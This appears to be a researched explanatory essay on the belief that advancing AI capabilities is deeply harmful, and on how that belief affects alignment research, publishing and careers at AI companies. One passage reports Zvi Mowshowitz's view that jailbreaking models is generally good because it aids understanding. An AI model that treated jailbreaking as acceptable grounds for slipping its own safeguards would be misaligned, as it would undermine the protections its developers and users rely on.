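# The claim that advancing AI capabilities is the worst thing one can do, and its effect on alignment research

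## What the claim says and who has made it

Many people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction also believe that making AI more capable is among the worst things a person can do. The belief took hold in a fairly small community of researchers, donors and bloggers who meet on websites such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time.) The belief affects decisions such as whether to take a job at an AI company or publish a result. Critics in the same community argue that it keeps worried people out of AI and barely slows development.

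In this debate, "capabilities" are what an AI system can do, and capabilities work is research or engineering meant to make the most advanced systems able to do more. "Alignment research" is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and on finding out whether they do. The "frontier" means the most capable systems at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "Timelines" are estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work, a level usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. To "shorten timelines" is to bring that date forward.

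### Why time might run out

Proponents of the claim argue that an AI far more capable than people, pursuing goals its builders did not intend, could kill everyone. They say that nobody yet knows how to give such a system the right goals reliably, and that finding out will take years. Some of that work has to be done in sequence, so adding people would not speed it up. Anyone who brings AGI nearer therefore takes away time that alignment research needs.

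Someone can accept the danger and still doubt the step about sequence. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies alignment, defended that step in *A note about differential technological development*. He was responding to an excuse he kept hearing, that a piece of research that advances capabilities does good on balance because it advances alignment more.

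He gave a hypothetical example in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 researchers would finish them in five years. The other 100 form four blocks that each take 25 years however many people work on them, so the whole job needs at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If some piece of work brings AGI two years closer, there is too little time, even if that work also completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

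Soares invented the numbers, and he says his real picture is more complicated. In his toy model, losing two years matters only near a threshold. If AGI is forty years off, the loss makes no difference, and if it is twenty years off, the project would have failed anyway. Nobody knows how long the serial work will take or when AGI will come, so each lost year has some chance of being the one that mattered. That is enough to make shortening timelines bad, but it doesn't establish how bad a particular paper or job is.

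Soares thinks thousands of people can study how present systems behave at the same time, but that finding the right concepts is serial work. He compares it to general relativity, which he thinks needed somebody to go away and think for years, and he suspects that alignment may have to replace its basic concepts several times. A capabilities researcher with a conscience might answer that all this will go faster once there is an artificial mind to study, and that talent and money will pour in at that point. Soares replies that there would then be many researchers but little time left, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, the field publishes its insights, security is poor, and excited people will persuade themselves to press on.

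One reader pointed out that engineering parallelises very well, citing the speed of wartime technology. The reply was that alignment is not yet engineering, since nobody can say even in principle what the job would involve. Another reader thought it might be enough to have rough alignment techniques that work for the next generation of systems, which could then help to align the one after. If that works, the 25-year blocks can be removed from the model. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also appears to reject the idea that safety work parallelises less well than other AI work, according to an answer to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, which cites a podcast interview with him. Another commenter wanted Soares to put a number on the harm, because nearly every action has some effect on timelines and other effects often outweigh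 it. These are all judgements about research that nobody has done yet, and nobody has measurements that would decide between them.

### Differential technological development

The worry that AI capabilities will arrive before alignment is older than today's AI systems. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought slower economic growth would probably be good for humanity ("FAI" is friendly AI, his term at the time for aligned AI). *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a summary on LessWrong, gives his reasons: safety work depends more on insights that build on one another, while unfriendly AI gains more from brute computing power.

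Soares's title borrows a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, because a ban will fail somewhere. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so he thought they should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against destructive nanotechnology should come before the nanotechnology itself.

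Bostrom's list of technologies worth having early includes superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which is relevant to anyone who cites that paper against AI work. He reasoned that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever happens, and that having it could reduce many other risks in the meantime.

The principle also leaves room for the excuse that Soares attacks. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes wanting technologies to arrive in a better order from wanting more time before one of them arrives. Bostrom's principle concerns order, and a researcher who moves alignment two steps forward and capabilities one step seems to have improved the order. Soares wants more time, and by that standard the same researcher has used up time that can't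 be recovered. Much of the disagreement over research that advances both alignment and capabilities is about which of these two goals to pursue.

### What the statements say

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, published *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* on 1 March 2023 (Mowshowitz, 2023). In it he answered questions people had asked him about living with the prospect of catastrophe, such as whether to save for retirement and whether to have children. He said yes to both. Asked to rate how bad various activities were, he said that working directly on capabilities and working directly to fund such work both seemed "maximally bad".

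The rest of Mowshowitz's answer is milder. He thought building applications on existing models was less bad than improving the models, though a promising application worried him because it draws in money for more capabilities work. He called spreading hype "not great" but doubted that most people could do much harm that way. He had no objection to everyday use. He called it generally good to test the limits of models and to jailbreak them (get them to break their own rules), because he thought this helps people understand and perhaps align the systems more than it advances them. He advised against investing in any AI company that might be short of funds, but considered Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft so rich that their share price hardly matters. He presented all of this as his personal view. He also warned that people who go into AI to help end up, by default, working mainly on capabilities.

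Two months later, Soares (2023) published *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, in which he called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and a significant contribution, in expectation, to the destruction of everything he loves. He asked people to stop if they were doing it "directly and purposefully for its own sake", but not if they were advancing capabilities as a regretted side effect of alignment research. He repeated this exception in the comments, adding that he would make some of those researchers' trade-offs differently. He thinks it is imperative to build AGI eventually, once people understand what they are doing.

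One commenter objected that the exemption leaves the request with no effect, because nobody who reads such a post thinks they are the one doing wrong, and everyone will classify their own work as a regretted side effect. Soares had already conceded that some people who simply want to do capabilities work will find an alignment reason for it. But he said that plenty of others openly push the frontier, and that it seemed worth making the request to them.

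The bluntest version of the claim comes from agrippa, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who kept meeting capabilities researchers at community gatherings and could not understand why everyone was so polite to them. Agrippa called capabilities work "the single worst thing" that he could do, compared it unfavourably with lobbying for the nuclear arms industry, and wanted the community to shun those who do it. He was objecting to ordinary product and research jobs at OpenAI and its competitors, and explicitly excluded people who think safety research requires some advance in capabilities. A respondent who had argued for more charity wrote four years later that agrippa had been closer to the truth, but that both of them should have asked whether anyone can clearly separate alignment research from capabilities research.

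People use similar words to defend norms of very different scope. The narrow norm condemns deliberate work to advance frontier AI capabilities. A wider one also condemns alignment research that raises general capability as a by-product (a "capabilities externality"). The widest condemns anything connected with AI, even writing an app or doing a doctorate. Agrippa's post and Soares's request fit the narrow norm. Mowshowitz extends it to funders and has some reservations about applications. Soares's serial-time argument is closer to the wider norm, since he thinks most research defended as "more alignment than capability" does net harm, but he denied that all alignment research with this risk is bad. None of the three told worried people to stay out of AI altogether.

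Some readers were unsure what the norm covered. In a comment on Soares's request, a job seeker who could not find safety work asked whether the request covered building web pages for OpenAI, running infrastructure at a smaller AI company, working for a hedge fund that invests in AI, or doing engineering at Google unrelated to AI. One reply went much further than Soares had, recommending work on applications of existing models and ruling out even building web pages for a frontier company.

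### The essay of October 2023 and Byrnes's reply

The fullest attack on the norm against advancing capabilities is a LessWrong essay, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023). The essay argues that people who set out to reduce the risk from AI now put delaying AI first, even when the two aims conflict. It adds that because almost anything can be seen as speeding up AI, they become afraid to do anything at all.

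The author sorts attempts to slow AI by whom they affect. Governments can regulate or ban AI, and their rules bind both people who fear the danger and people who think it is imaginary. Companies can agree among themselves to stop, but this binds only companies that are already worried. Individuals can stay out of AI or keep their results to themselves for fear of shortening timelines, which the author calls individual withdrawal. The essay argues only against individual withdrawal. Someone can think that one engineer's resignation achieves nothing and still support a plan like the one that the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, put forward in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries.

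Individual withdrawal takes three forms, one for each norm. "Capabilities withdrawal" is leaving or avoiding capabilities work. "Alignment withdrawal" is keeping alignment findings private, as MIRI decided in 2018 to do with most of its research, or dropping topics that might help people building AI. "General withdrawal" extends to start-ups, venture capital and online communities for AI art. The author thinks nearly all of this withdrawal does more harm than good. It slows AI slightly, but worried people give up their influence over AI companies and expert opinion. Alignment researchers also stop talking freely to one another and avoid promising ideas, because knowing how to build an aligned general intelligence involves knowing how to build a general intelligence.

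The essay leaves readers to judge how minor the effect on AI timelines is, which is a serious gap in an argument that weighs gains against losses. The author maintains that the trade is a bad one on almost any view of how valuable slowing AI is, which is hard to believe. In the comments, the author expects alignment not to be very hard and doubts that anyone will solve it by theorising without studying real systems. A reader with those expectations loses a lot by withdrawing, but one who shares Soares's expectations, and thinks that slow conceptual work decides the outcome, loses less and values each month of delay more.

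The author also presents Mowshowitz as stricter than he is. The essay classes his answer as general withdrawal and ends the quotation just before he approves of jailbreaking and everyday use. The author later imagines a student who avoids a doctorate because "Zvi said that advancing capabilities is the worst thing you could do". This is unfair to Mowshowitz, but it suggests how a warning about one kind of work can become broader as people pass it on.

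Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to alignment research, replied beneath the essay that most of the downsides it lists are real, but disputed that they justify a general verdict. He wrote that somebody who joins OpenAI to promote safety should keep asking what he is working on, whether he is advocating what he came to advocate, and whether his colleagues are changing him more than he is changing them. An investor should ask what would have happened without his money. Silence seems to Byrnes clearly right when an idea is important if true and others are bound to find it on the way to AGI. A researcher can keep thinking about such an idea privately and discuss it freely once somebody else has published it. Byrnes says he makes such choices all the time, finds them stressful, and never learns whether he chose correctly.

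The author replied that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines and asked only how to reduce AI risk. The author argued that fear makes people believe in vague harms and distrust equally vague benefits. Byrnes thought this was confused, because having more time for safety research is one way to reduce AI risk. Byrnes argued that some actions shorten timelines a great deal for a tiny safety benefit, while others shorten them only slightly for a large one, and that someone who ignores timelines cannot tell which is which.

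Byrnes's logic is plainly right, and one can accept the essay's better points without ignoring timelines. But his rule is hard to follow because it requires estimating an action's counterfactual effect, meaning how much it changes what would have happened otherwise. A student choosing a first research topic has very little information on which to base that estimate.

### The lives that delay would cost

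Some people reject the claim outright. One critic borrowed Soares's own word and replied that failing to advance AI is highly antisocial, because it prolongs misery that a powerful technology could end. The most developed form of this argument now comes from Bostrom himself. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) observes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares humanity to a heart patient who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation when refusing it could also be fatal.

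His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well and medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises expected lifespan whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33 per cent.

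Bostrom then considers the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In most of his cases the best delay is a few years at most, and for many settings he recommends moving quickly to AGI capability and pausing briefly before full deployment. That is nearly the opposite of Soares's advice. It depends on developers being able to pause once they have a dangerous system, and Soares expects them to fail at this.

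The mathematician Olle Häggström found the paper appalling. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) agrees that an aligned superintelligence could extend life enormously, but he objects to what Bostrom leaves out. The calculation counts only people alive today, so it ignores the generations that extinction would prevent. It measures length and quality of life but not what people want, and Häggström guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. It also omits consent, which he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give first. Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only existing people. In a footnote he cites his own earlier result that very long delays can be best once future people are counted, and in the preface to the forum copy he warns that other important factors would bear on an overall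 verdict.

Even for people now alive, the deaths that occur during a delay do not settle whether the delay is worthwhile. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is a little under 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If only the number of lives matters, and a successful AI would end those deaths at once, a year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The argument from lives lost therefore depends on how much a year of research reduces that risk. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls gradually as the work goes on. In Soares's toy model, the early years do not reduce the risk at all, and safety depends entirely on still having the last year.

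## A newcomer who feared to publish, and the evidence that others are deterred

People new to alignment research have to decide what to publish before they know enough to judge the effects. In April 2023 one newcomer wrote on LessWrong, in *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, that he had an idea he wanted to publish but could not tell whether publishing it was safe. ("Prosaic" alignment research deals with the kinds of AI system that companies already build, and an "s-risk" is a risk of suffering on an enormous scale.) He later added a note at the top saying that he no longer stood by the post as strongly, and that his refusal to risk advancing capabilities at all had held back his own progress.

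### What the author feared

The author worried that a piece of alignment research might advance capabilities more than alignment, either directly, by giving capabilities researchers something to build on, or indirectly, by making AI easier to sell and so adding to the hype. He also worried about techniques that only partly work. He cited The Waluigi Effect, another LessWrong post, which argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly) probably makes a catastrophe more likely. If partial alignment leaves people alive but suffering, a technique could lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of something worse.

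He distrusted his own reassurances. While developing an idea, he would think it might matter for alignment, but when he wanted to post it, he would think it probably wasn't that good anyway. He also told himself he was too new for his work to have any real impact. To guard against such excuses, he proposed a short test with three quantities, adapted from a model by Paul Christiano, and advised anyone still unsure to consult a more experienced researcher, as he was already doing with his own idea.

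This advice strongly favours not publishing. The author called the quantities "nigh unknowable" and suggested that if the case for publishing depends on one of them turning out well, open publication may not be safe. He added that one careful person's analysis is no evidence that publishing is safe. A beginner who took this literally would keep almost everything private.

### Nanda's reply and the author's change of mind

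Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments on *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* that the excuse about being too new was "just clearly correct" for newcomers. Believing that your work matters is exciting and motivating, he wrote, but the belief is very likely to be wrong, and people improve by being wrong repeatedly. He said newcomers "wildly overthink the harms of publishing", which makes them anxious and more likely to give up on the field, and he wished people would stop encouraging this.

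Another commenter agreed, despite being quite concerned that the alignment field had done major harm by accelerating capabilities. This commenter thought anyone's first pieces of research were very unlikely to make a huge difference. The commenter worried instead about people who had been in the field for a long time and had made headway on the broader problems of AGI, and about those who set out to accelerate capabilities.

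The author replied that overrating your own research is a harmless mistake, but that wrongly assuming it is safe to publish can have irreversible consequences. Nanda pointed out that almost any internet comment has irreversible consequences, so the author needed to show that the consequences of publishing would also be large. He found the test full of "ridiculously hard questions" that he would struggle to apply to his own work. He also saw a downside in telling a nervous beginner to find a senior reviewer, since he himself would publish fewer blog posts if he had to run each one past somebody like Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research.

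The author conceded the objection about capabilities but not the one about s-risks. He thought his idea was good enough to post, so if it was safe only because nobody would ever use it, he seemed to be counting on it to fail. That tension is real, but I think it justifies less caution than he concluded. A beginner's post is a long way from a deployed system, and criticism from other researchers is one of the main ways he could learn that the technique would be unsafe to use.

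In his later note, he accepts Nanda's criticism outright. He had been too new to judge how dangerous a piece of research might be if it spread, and had been "hellbent" on never advancing capabilities, even slightly or indirectly. He still thinks it right to withhold research that blatantly advances capabilities, and he left the analysis up in case it was useful. The note is good evidence about one person, because he is criticising his own earlier position and had little to gain from doing so. But he doesn't say what he failed to learn or publish, how much time he lost, or that he left the field.

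### Christiano's model

Christiano had proposed the model in a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post by people at Conjecture, an alignment start-up. The post argued that anyone who wants to advance capabilities for the sake of alignment should need overwhelming evidence, because money and prestige reward people for finding excuses. Christiano agreed that safety researchers should, other things being equal, choose topics that accelerate capabilities as little as possible. He doubted that this should weigh much in the choice, and asked for numbers. His model has three quantities:

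- *A* is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1 or 10 per cent, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- *B* is how much those researchers accelerate capabilities by accident if they never worry about it, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 per cent.
- *C* is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the good of bringing safety research forward by a month. He guessed 10, on the view that safety research is about a tenth of the useful preparation going on in the world, all of which loses time when AI arrives sooner.

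If *A* and *B* are both 10 per cent and *C* is 10, a month of work by safety researchers brings capabilities forward by *A* × *B*, or 1 per cent of a month, which is about seven hours. Multiplying by *C* gives about three days of lost safety progress, so the accidental harm is a tenth of the benefit of the month's safety work. In general, harm as a fraction of benefit is *A* × *B* × *C*, and the result depends enormously on the inputs.

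| Assumptions | *A* | *B* | *C* | Harm as a multiple of the safety benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess, with safety work defined broadly | 10% | 10% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Christiano's guess, with safety work defined narrowly | 1% | 10% | 10 | 0.01 |
| Safety work advances capabilities as much as capabilities work does | 10% | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| A more pessimistic illustration | 10% | 50% | 100 | 5 |

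None of these figures is a measurement. In the last row, the accidental harm is five times the value of the safety work, so the field would do better to stop.

The model does account for one objection in the Conjecture post, that contributions to capabilities will add up if every alignment researcher dismisses his own as too small to matter. Christiano's calculation covers the whole field and assumes that no safety researcher ever thinks about the problem. With his guesses, the field's combined work speeds up capabilities by at most 1 per cent.

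Christiano thought most corrections would lower the harm further. The simple version treats capabilities research as the only thing that shortens timelines, but he put its share below 30 per cent and attributed the rest to things like better computing hardware, experience with products and more trained people. His final estimate of the harm was about 1 per cent of the value of safety progress.

He weighed this against the loss from avoiding such research. If safety researchers refused to touch 30 per cent of possible topics, he thought they would lose much more than 30 per cent of their output, because they would crowd into the remaining topics, where each extra person would add less. He guessed that the loss would be at least two to four times as bad as scaling everything down by 30 per cent. Four times 30 per cent is more than everything the field produces, so the guess is very rough. But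 even a 60 per cent loss would be far worse than the 1 or even 10 per cent harm it avoided.

The main disagreement is over *B*. Christiano reported that others in the safety community seem to put it at about 100 per cent, and often at ten times that for what they consider good alignment work. They think an insight into how minds work could do more for capabilities than ordinary engineering does. Christiano accepted that *B* = 100 per cent would make the problem worth thinking about, and that a value ten times higher would make it a major consideration in choosing projects. He also said that Soares had given no real evidence or argument for his claim about serial work. If Soares is right, losing a month does more harm than Christiano assumes, and *C* should be higher.

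Some people who call a piece of safety research harmful really think it does nothing for safety. Christiano said this was the most common objection and that people who hold it should say so openly, since useless work is a bad choice even if it does no harm.

### What the model leaves out

*A*, *B* and *C* are averages for a whole field, but a researcher has to decide about a single paper. If a few results by experienced people cause most of the accidental acceleration, the average is a poor estimate of the danger of those results and too high for everyone else's. The worried commenter told the newcomer something close to this.

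Christiano's figure for *A* may also be too low, because he compares safety researchers with all AI researchers, many of whom work on problems that have little to do with the frontier. If only a tenth of AI researchers advance the frontier, safety researchers who work on frontier models are a much larger share of that group than of the whole field. His model also gives every month equal value, whereas in Soares's example a lost month matters only if it is the one that crosses the threshold. And it leaves out a possibility he raised elsewhere in the same discussion, that faster progress now means somewhat slower progress later.

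For newcomers, the model's most important omission is their own development. It takes the number and skill of safety researchers as given, so it leaves out people who quit the field out of anxiety, or who stay but learn slowly because they avoid half of the interesting problems.

The April post adapted the model into a test for a single publication, which it said would take only a few minutes, but the adaptation doesn't quite work. It redefined *A* as the number of people who would use the publication for alignment divided by the number who would use it for capabilities, so a high *A* became a reason to publish. It also inverted *C*, making it the good of faster alignment divided by the harm of faster capabilities, so a high *C* was a reason to publish too. But *B* remained a measure of accidental capabilities progress, so a high *B* was a reason not to publish. Multiplying the three numbers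 therefore doesn't give a ratio of harm to benefit, and the post gave no other rule for combining them.

### Students and people teaching themselves

In another LessWrong discussion, someone learning deep learning described constantly having ideas for improving it. Most of the ideas failed when tried, had already been done, or turned out to be more complicated than expected, but the commenter learned a great deal from each attempt. Someone afraid of shortening timelines would have dropped each idea without testing it. This would not have delayed AGI, and that person would have understood AI less well and thought AGI was more imminent, because they would have had so many apparently brilliant ideas and never seen them fail.

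The same commenter had seen a prospective doctoral student worry that a machine learning degree might require capabilities research. Someone had advised the student to make sure that any such research wasn't particularly important. The commenter thought this was terrible advice, because deliberately holding back for years would do the most damage early in a career, when people have the most to learn, and one student's absence would hardly delay AGI at all.

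A critic in the discussion agreed that people should try out their ideas but objected to calling the expected harm "about zero". Most people's expected effect on alignment is also about zero, the critic said, so a student can't dismiss the harm as negligible and still count the benefit. This is a fair objection to Nanda's argument too, because a beginner's first paper is unlikely to advance alignment for the same reason it is unlikely to advance capabilities. The argument for publishing early work therefore depends mostly on the skill the beginner gains and the feedback readers provide.

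The critic also suggested that people do whatever research teaches them most and, if they happen to find something that does advance capabilities, keep it to themselves. This works well for somebody studying alone, but it is harder for a doctoral student, who has to publish for their career. The critic thought it bad for such a student to seek out research on the critical path to AGI, but guessed that most doctorates in machine learning don't meaningfully advance general capabilities, because they concern problems that better general models will make obsolete.

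These accounts are weak evidence that the norm deters people. The learner who drops every idea is hypothetical, invented by someone who did try out his own ideas. The doctoral student was real, but the story is second-hand and leaves out whether the student enrolled. The student in *I Would Have Solved Alignment* who avoids a doctorate is imaginary too. Nanda's testimony is better, since he says he has seen many newcomers become paralysed and anxious. But he gives no numbers, and a prominent researcher may hear disproportionately from people worried enough to ask him for advice.

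### Social pressure

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gave more direct testimony that people feel pressure to avoid capabilities work. The Conjecture post had argued that incentives push people towards capabilities, and Shah replied that this had not been his experience. He thought many alignment researchers were more affected by discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity, and by pressure from effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong) to work on safety instead. He said that this social pressure was one of the main influences on him, along with a desire to do something important, and that the discomfort used to affect him a good deal as well.

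Conjecture's side answered that alignment researchers also live among people who build AI, and that money and status in the wider world favour capabilities work. Both claims can be true, because the pressure on a person depends on the people around them. A commenter in the same thread who had joined OpenAI felt pulled towards capabilities work by funding and prestige, but tried to avoid advancing capabilities where possible.

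Others have had a similar impression of the community. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* says that people worried about extinction have tended to dismiss plans for slowing AI down but favor the norm against actively speeding it up. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* complained that LessWrong rewards people more than is reasonable for being "capabilities cautious". These remarks suggest that people feel social pressure to follow the norm, but they don't show that it has stopped anyone from doing useful work. Some of the people it deters from taking frontier capabilities jobs are also people its supporters want to deter.

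### What surveys can show

The most relevant survey is from AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, recruited almost entirely through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The company offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, meaning anyone with a grant currently funding their alignment research. Only about 40 per cent of the respondents had been involved in the field for two years or more.

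Respondents generally disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done". They also disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Yet more than 60 per cent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Evidently many alignment researchers want AI to slow down but don't think they should give up research that might speed it up a little.

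The wording of the statements limits what one can conclude from the answers. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so a very cautious researcher could reject the first statement while avoiding every project with a substantial risk. The phrase "mutually exclusive" is just as extreme. AE Studio explains the answers by saying that researchers think capabilities are advancing too fast for alignment work to add much. This is an interpretation, and the company has an interest in the result, which it said bore on its own research agenda.

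Perhaps more revealingly, the respondents wrongly expected the community to regard capabilities and alignment as incompatible. They also wrongly expected most of their colleagues to think AGI would arrive within five years, and underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before then. In each case they overestimated how alarmed other alignment researchers were. A norm can deter people even if few of them believe in it, because each person expects the others to disapprove. The survey had no question about whether anyone had dropped a project for fear of disapproval, so it remains a guess that this happened here.

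AE Studio also gave respondents standard personality questionnaires. Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotion, and fewer than 15 per cent showed a strong appetite for risk. The company suggested that such traits may draw people to the problem and keep them from bold work. If so, a warning about accidental harm will most affect the people who least need it, which fits Nanda's account of anxious newcomers. But anxious people hesitate to publish for many reasons, including fear of looking foolish, and they may cite danger to the world because it is a more respectable reason.

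More polling of this kind would help to establish what researchers believe about each other. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, by the alignment research group CaML, describes a poll that a panel of 15 alignment researchers had already taken, and aims to compare their answers with the wider community's. CaML said that many people it had talked to had very different intuitions about where the community stands on the poll's questions.

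A survey of people in the field misses those the norm has affected most. Someone who gave up on alignment research in the first month doesn't hold a grant, and someone who never applied may not read the forums where AE Studio recruited. The survey's main result is therefore hard to interpret, because most current alignment researchers would disagree with the strict version of the norm whether the norm deters almost nobody or has already driven out everyone who took that version seriously.

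To tell these apart, researchers would have to start following people before they enter the field. Training programmes for alignment researchers could ask every applicant about the norm, then ask all of them a year or two later, including those who had left, what they had worked on, what they had dropped and why. Unpublished ideas would still be harder to count, because an author who keeps an idea private for fear of its effects has a reason not to describe it in a survey.

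## Whether worried people should work at AI companies

Someone who worries about AI and has learned enough to be useful has to decide where to work. The companies that build the most capable models pay well, but nearly every job there helps the company advance faster. The job seeker who asked in the comments on Soares's *Request* which jobs the norm forbids had found safety work hard to get outside the United States. His fallback was to join an AI company, learn there, and either contribute to safety from inside or move into safety work later as a more experienced engineer. So many jobs now involve AI that he didn't know how to judge an offer. The strict answer he got ruled out even web work at a frontier company.

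Another reader thought his difficulty showed that alignment research was short of money, and suggested that alignment organisations hire such people simply to keep them out of capabilities research. A third expected this to backfire by giving people a reason to go into capabilities work. That commenter also said that the degrees and jobs closest to alignment make the problem worse, which leaves a beginner few harmless ways to learn.

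### What Mowshowitz and 80,000 Hours advise

Mowshowitz gave a fuller answer in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. He said that a worried person can reasonably take a safety job at an AI company after checking that the work is real safety work and will not end up as capabilities work. He ruled out building frontier models to gain influence or "career capital" (skills, contacts and reputation). He estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways, and he told listeners not to join them. He called doing so "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger.

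He pointed out that people can learn to work with AI at almost any other company that uses it, while contributing far less to the danger. He also thought that years of building a career inside a corporation change what a person wants, so someone who joins to be a good influence should not expect to be the same person three years later. He was more lenient about Anthropic, where he thought a job could be reasonable for somebody who had investigated the company and would quit at once if asked to do something bad.

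Mowshowitz called himself a moderate because he knew reasonable people who wanted nothing to do with any AI company. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes roughly their position. Its author argues that no company has a workable approach to aligning AI smarter than people and that one more researcher will not improve the odds much. A company might also bar its researchers from taking an important alignment insight elsewhere.

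Wiblin replied to Mowshowitz that "it's complicated". He said the advisers he consults roughly agree on most career questions, but on this one some sensible people think it's insane to turn down almost any role at a leading AI company.

The written guidance, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), gives the same two-word verdict. But the advice in the current version, which dates mostly from August 2024, is closer to Mowshowitz's view than that exchange suggests. It recommends jobs in alignment, governance and information security. It tells readers to avoid most others, from model research to sales and human resources, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed. An earlier version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, said that "many" roles could do a lot to reduce risk, and listed the chance to shape a company's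 approach to safety as an advantage. The current version says "some" roles, and describes influence over a company's culture as a bonus that should not be a big reason for joining.

This would settle most of the job seeker's questions. He would not build web pages for OpenAI unless he trusted its leaders. He could work on products that don't advance AI, or do ordinary software engineering at a large technology company, which are both among the alternatives 80,000 Hours suggests.

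80,000 Hours and Mowshowitz still disagree on two points. 80,000 Hours thinks that for many people a frontier company offers some of the best career capital in AI safety, whereas Mowshowitz rejects planning a career that way. 80,000 Hours also thinks that an unusually responsible company might reduce risk by staying ahead of careless ones, in which case even ordinary jobs there would help. It admits that colleagues can change a person's mind for bad reasons and that high pay makes it hard to leave, and it has heard of companies steering applicants for safety jobs towards other roles. It advises people who take these jobs to keep friends outside the company and enough money to quit.

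People who want a capabilities job often say that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak, because a company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that talent is scarce. It has more sympathy for the argument of an anonymous adviser, who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. The adviser reasoned that one more researcher would add only about 1/6,000 to capabilities work but might later lead a new area of safety research.

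The adviser's figure has the same problem as Christiano's share of safety researchers, since most of the authors counted worked far from the frontier. If a thousand people do the dangerous work, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's estimate, one more adds 0.1 per cent, six times the adviser's figure. That is still small, but the benefit weighed against it is a guess about what one person might achieve years later.

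*80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* argues that 80,000 Hours should go further, because OpenAI has been too manipulative and reckless for charities to help it recruit. The guidance contains a partial answer, that protecting powerful models from theft does good however irresponsible the company is. 80,000 Hours also has ties to the industry. It discloses that Holden Karnofsky, whose article it cites on what AI companies can do to reduce risk, co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president.

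### Why nobody treated AI companies like oil companies

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said in 2022 that readers of his posts on AI safety most often asked why the AI safety movement wasn't hostile to AI companies the way environmentalists are to oil companies. He imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties, and said that AI safety actually worked this way.

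Part of his explanation was that people worried about AI had founded the leading companies. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before co-founding DeepMind, OpenAI's founders presented it as a safeguard against dangerous AI, and safety researchers from OpenAI started Anthropic. According to Alexander, most of the $580 million Anthropic had raised by then came from effective altruists and rationalists.

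Alexander argued that shaming AI companies would do the most damage to the ones that responded to shame, and would hand the lead to companies that cared less, such as Facebook. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He made up the dates, and admitted that a thirty-year delay might change the answer by allowing a revolution in alignment. He also expected that if there were a campaign, the movement would lose the companies' well-funded safety teams and neutral AI researchers would turn against it.

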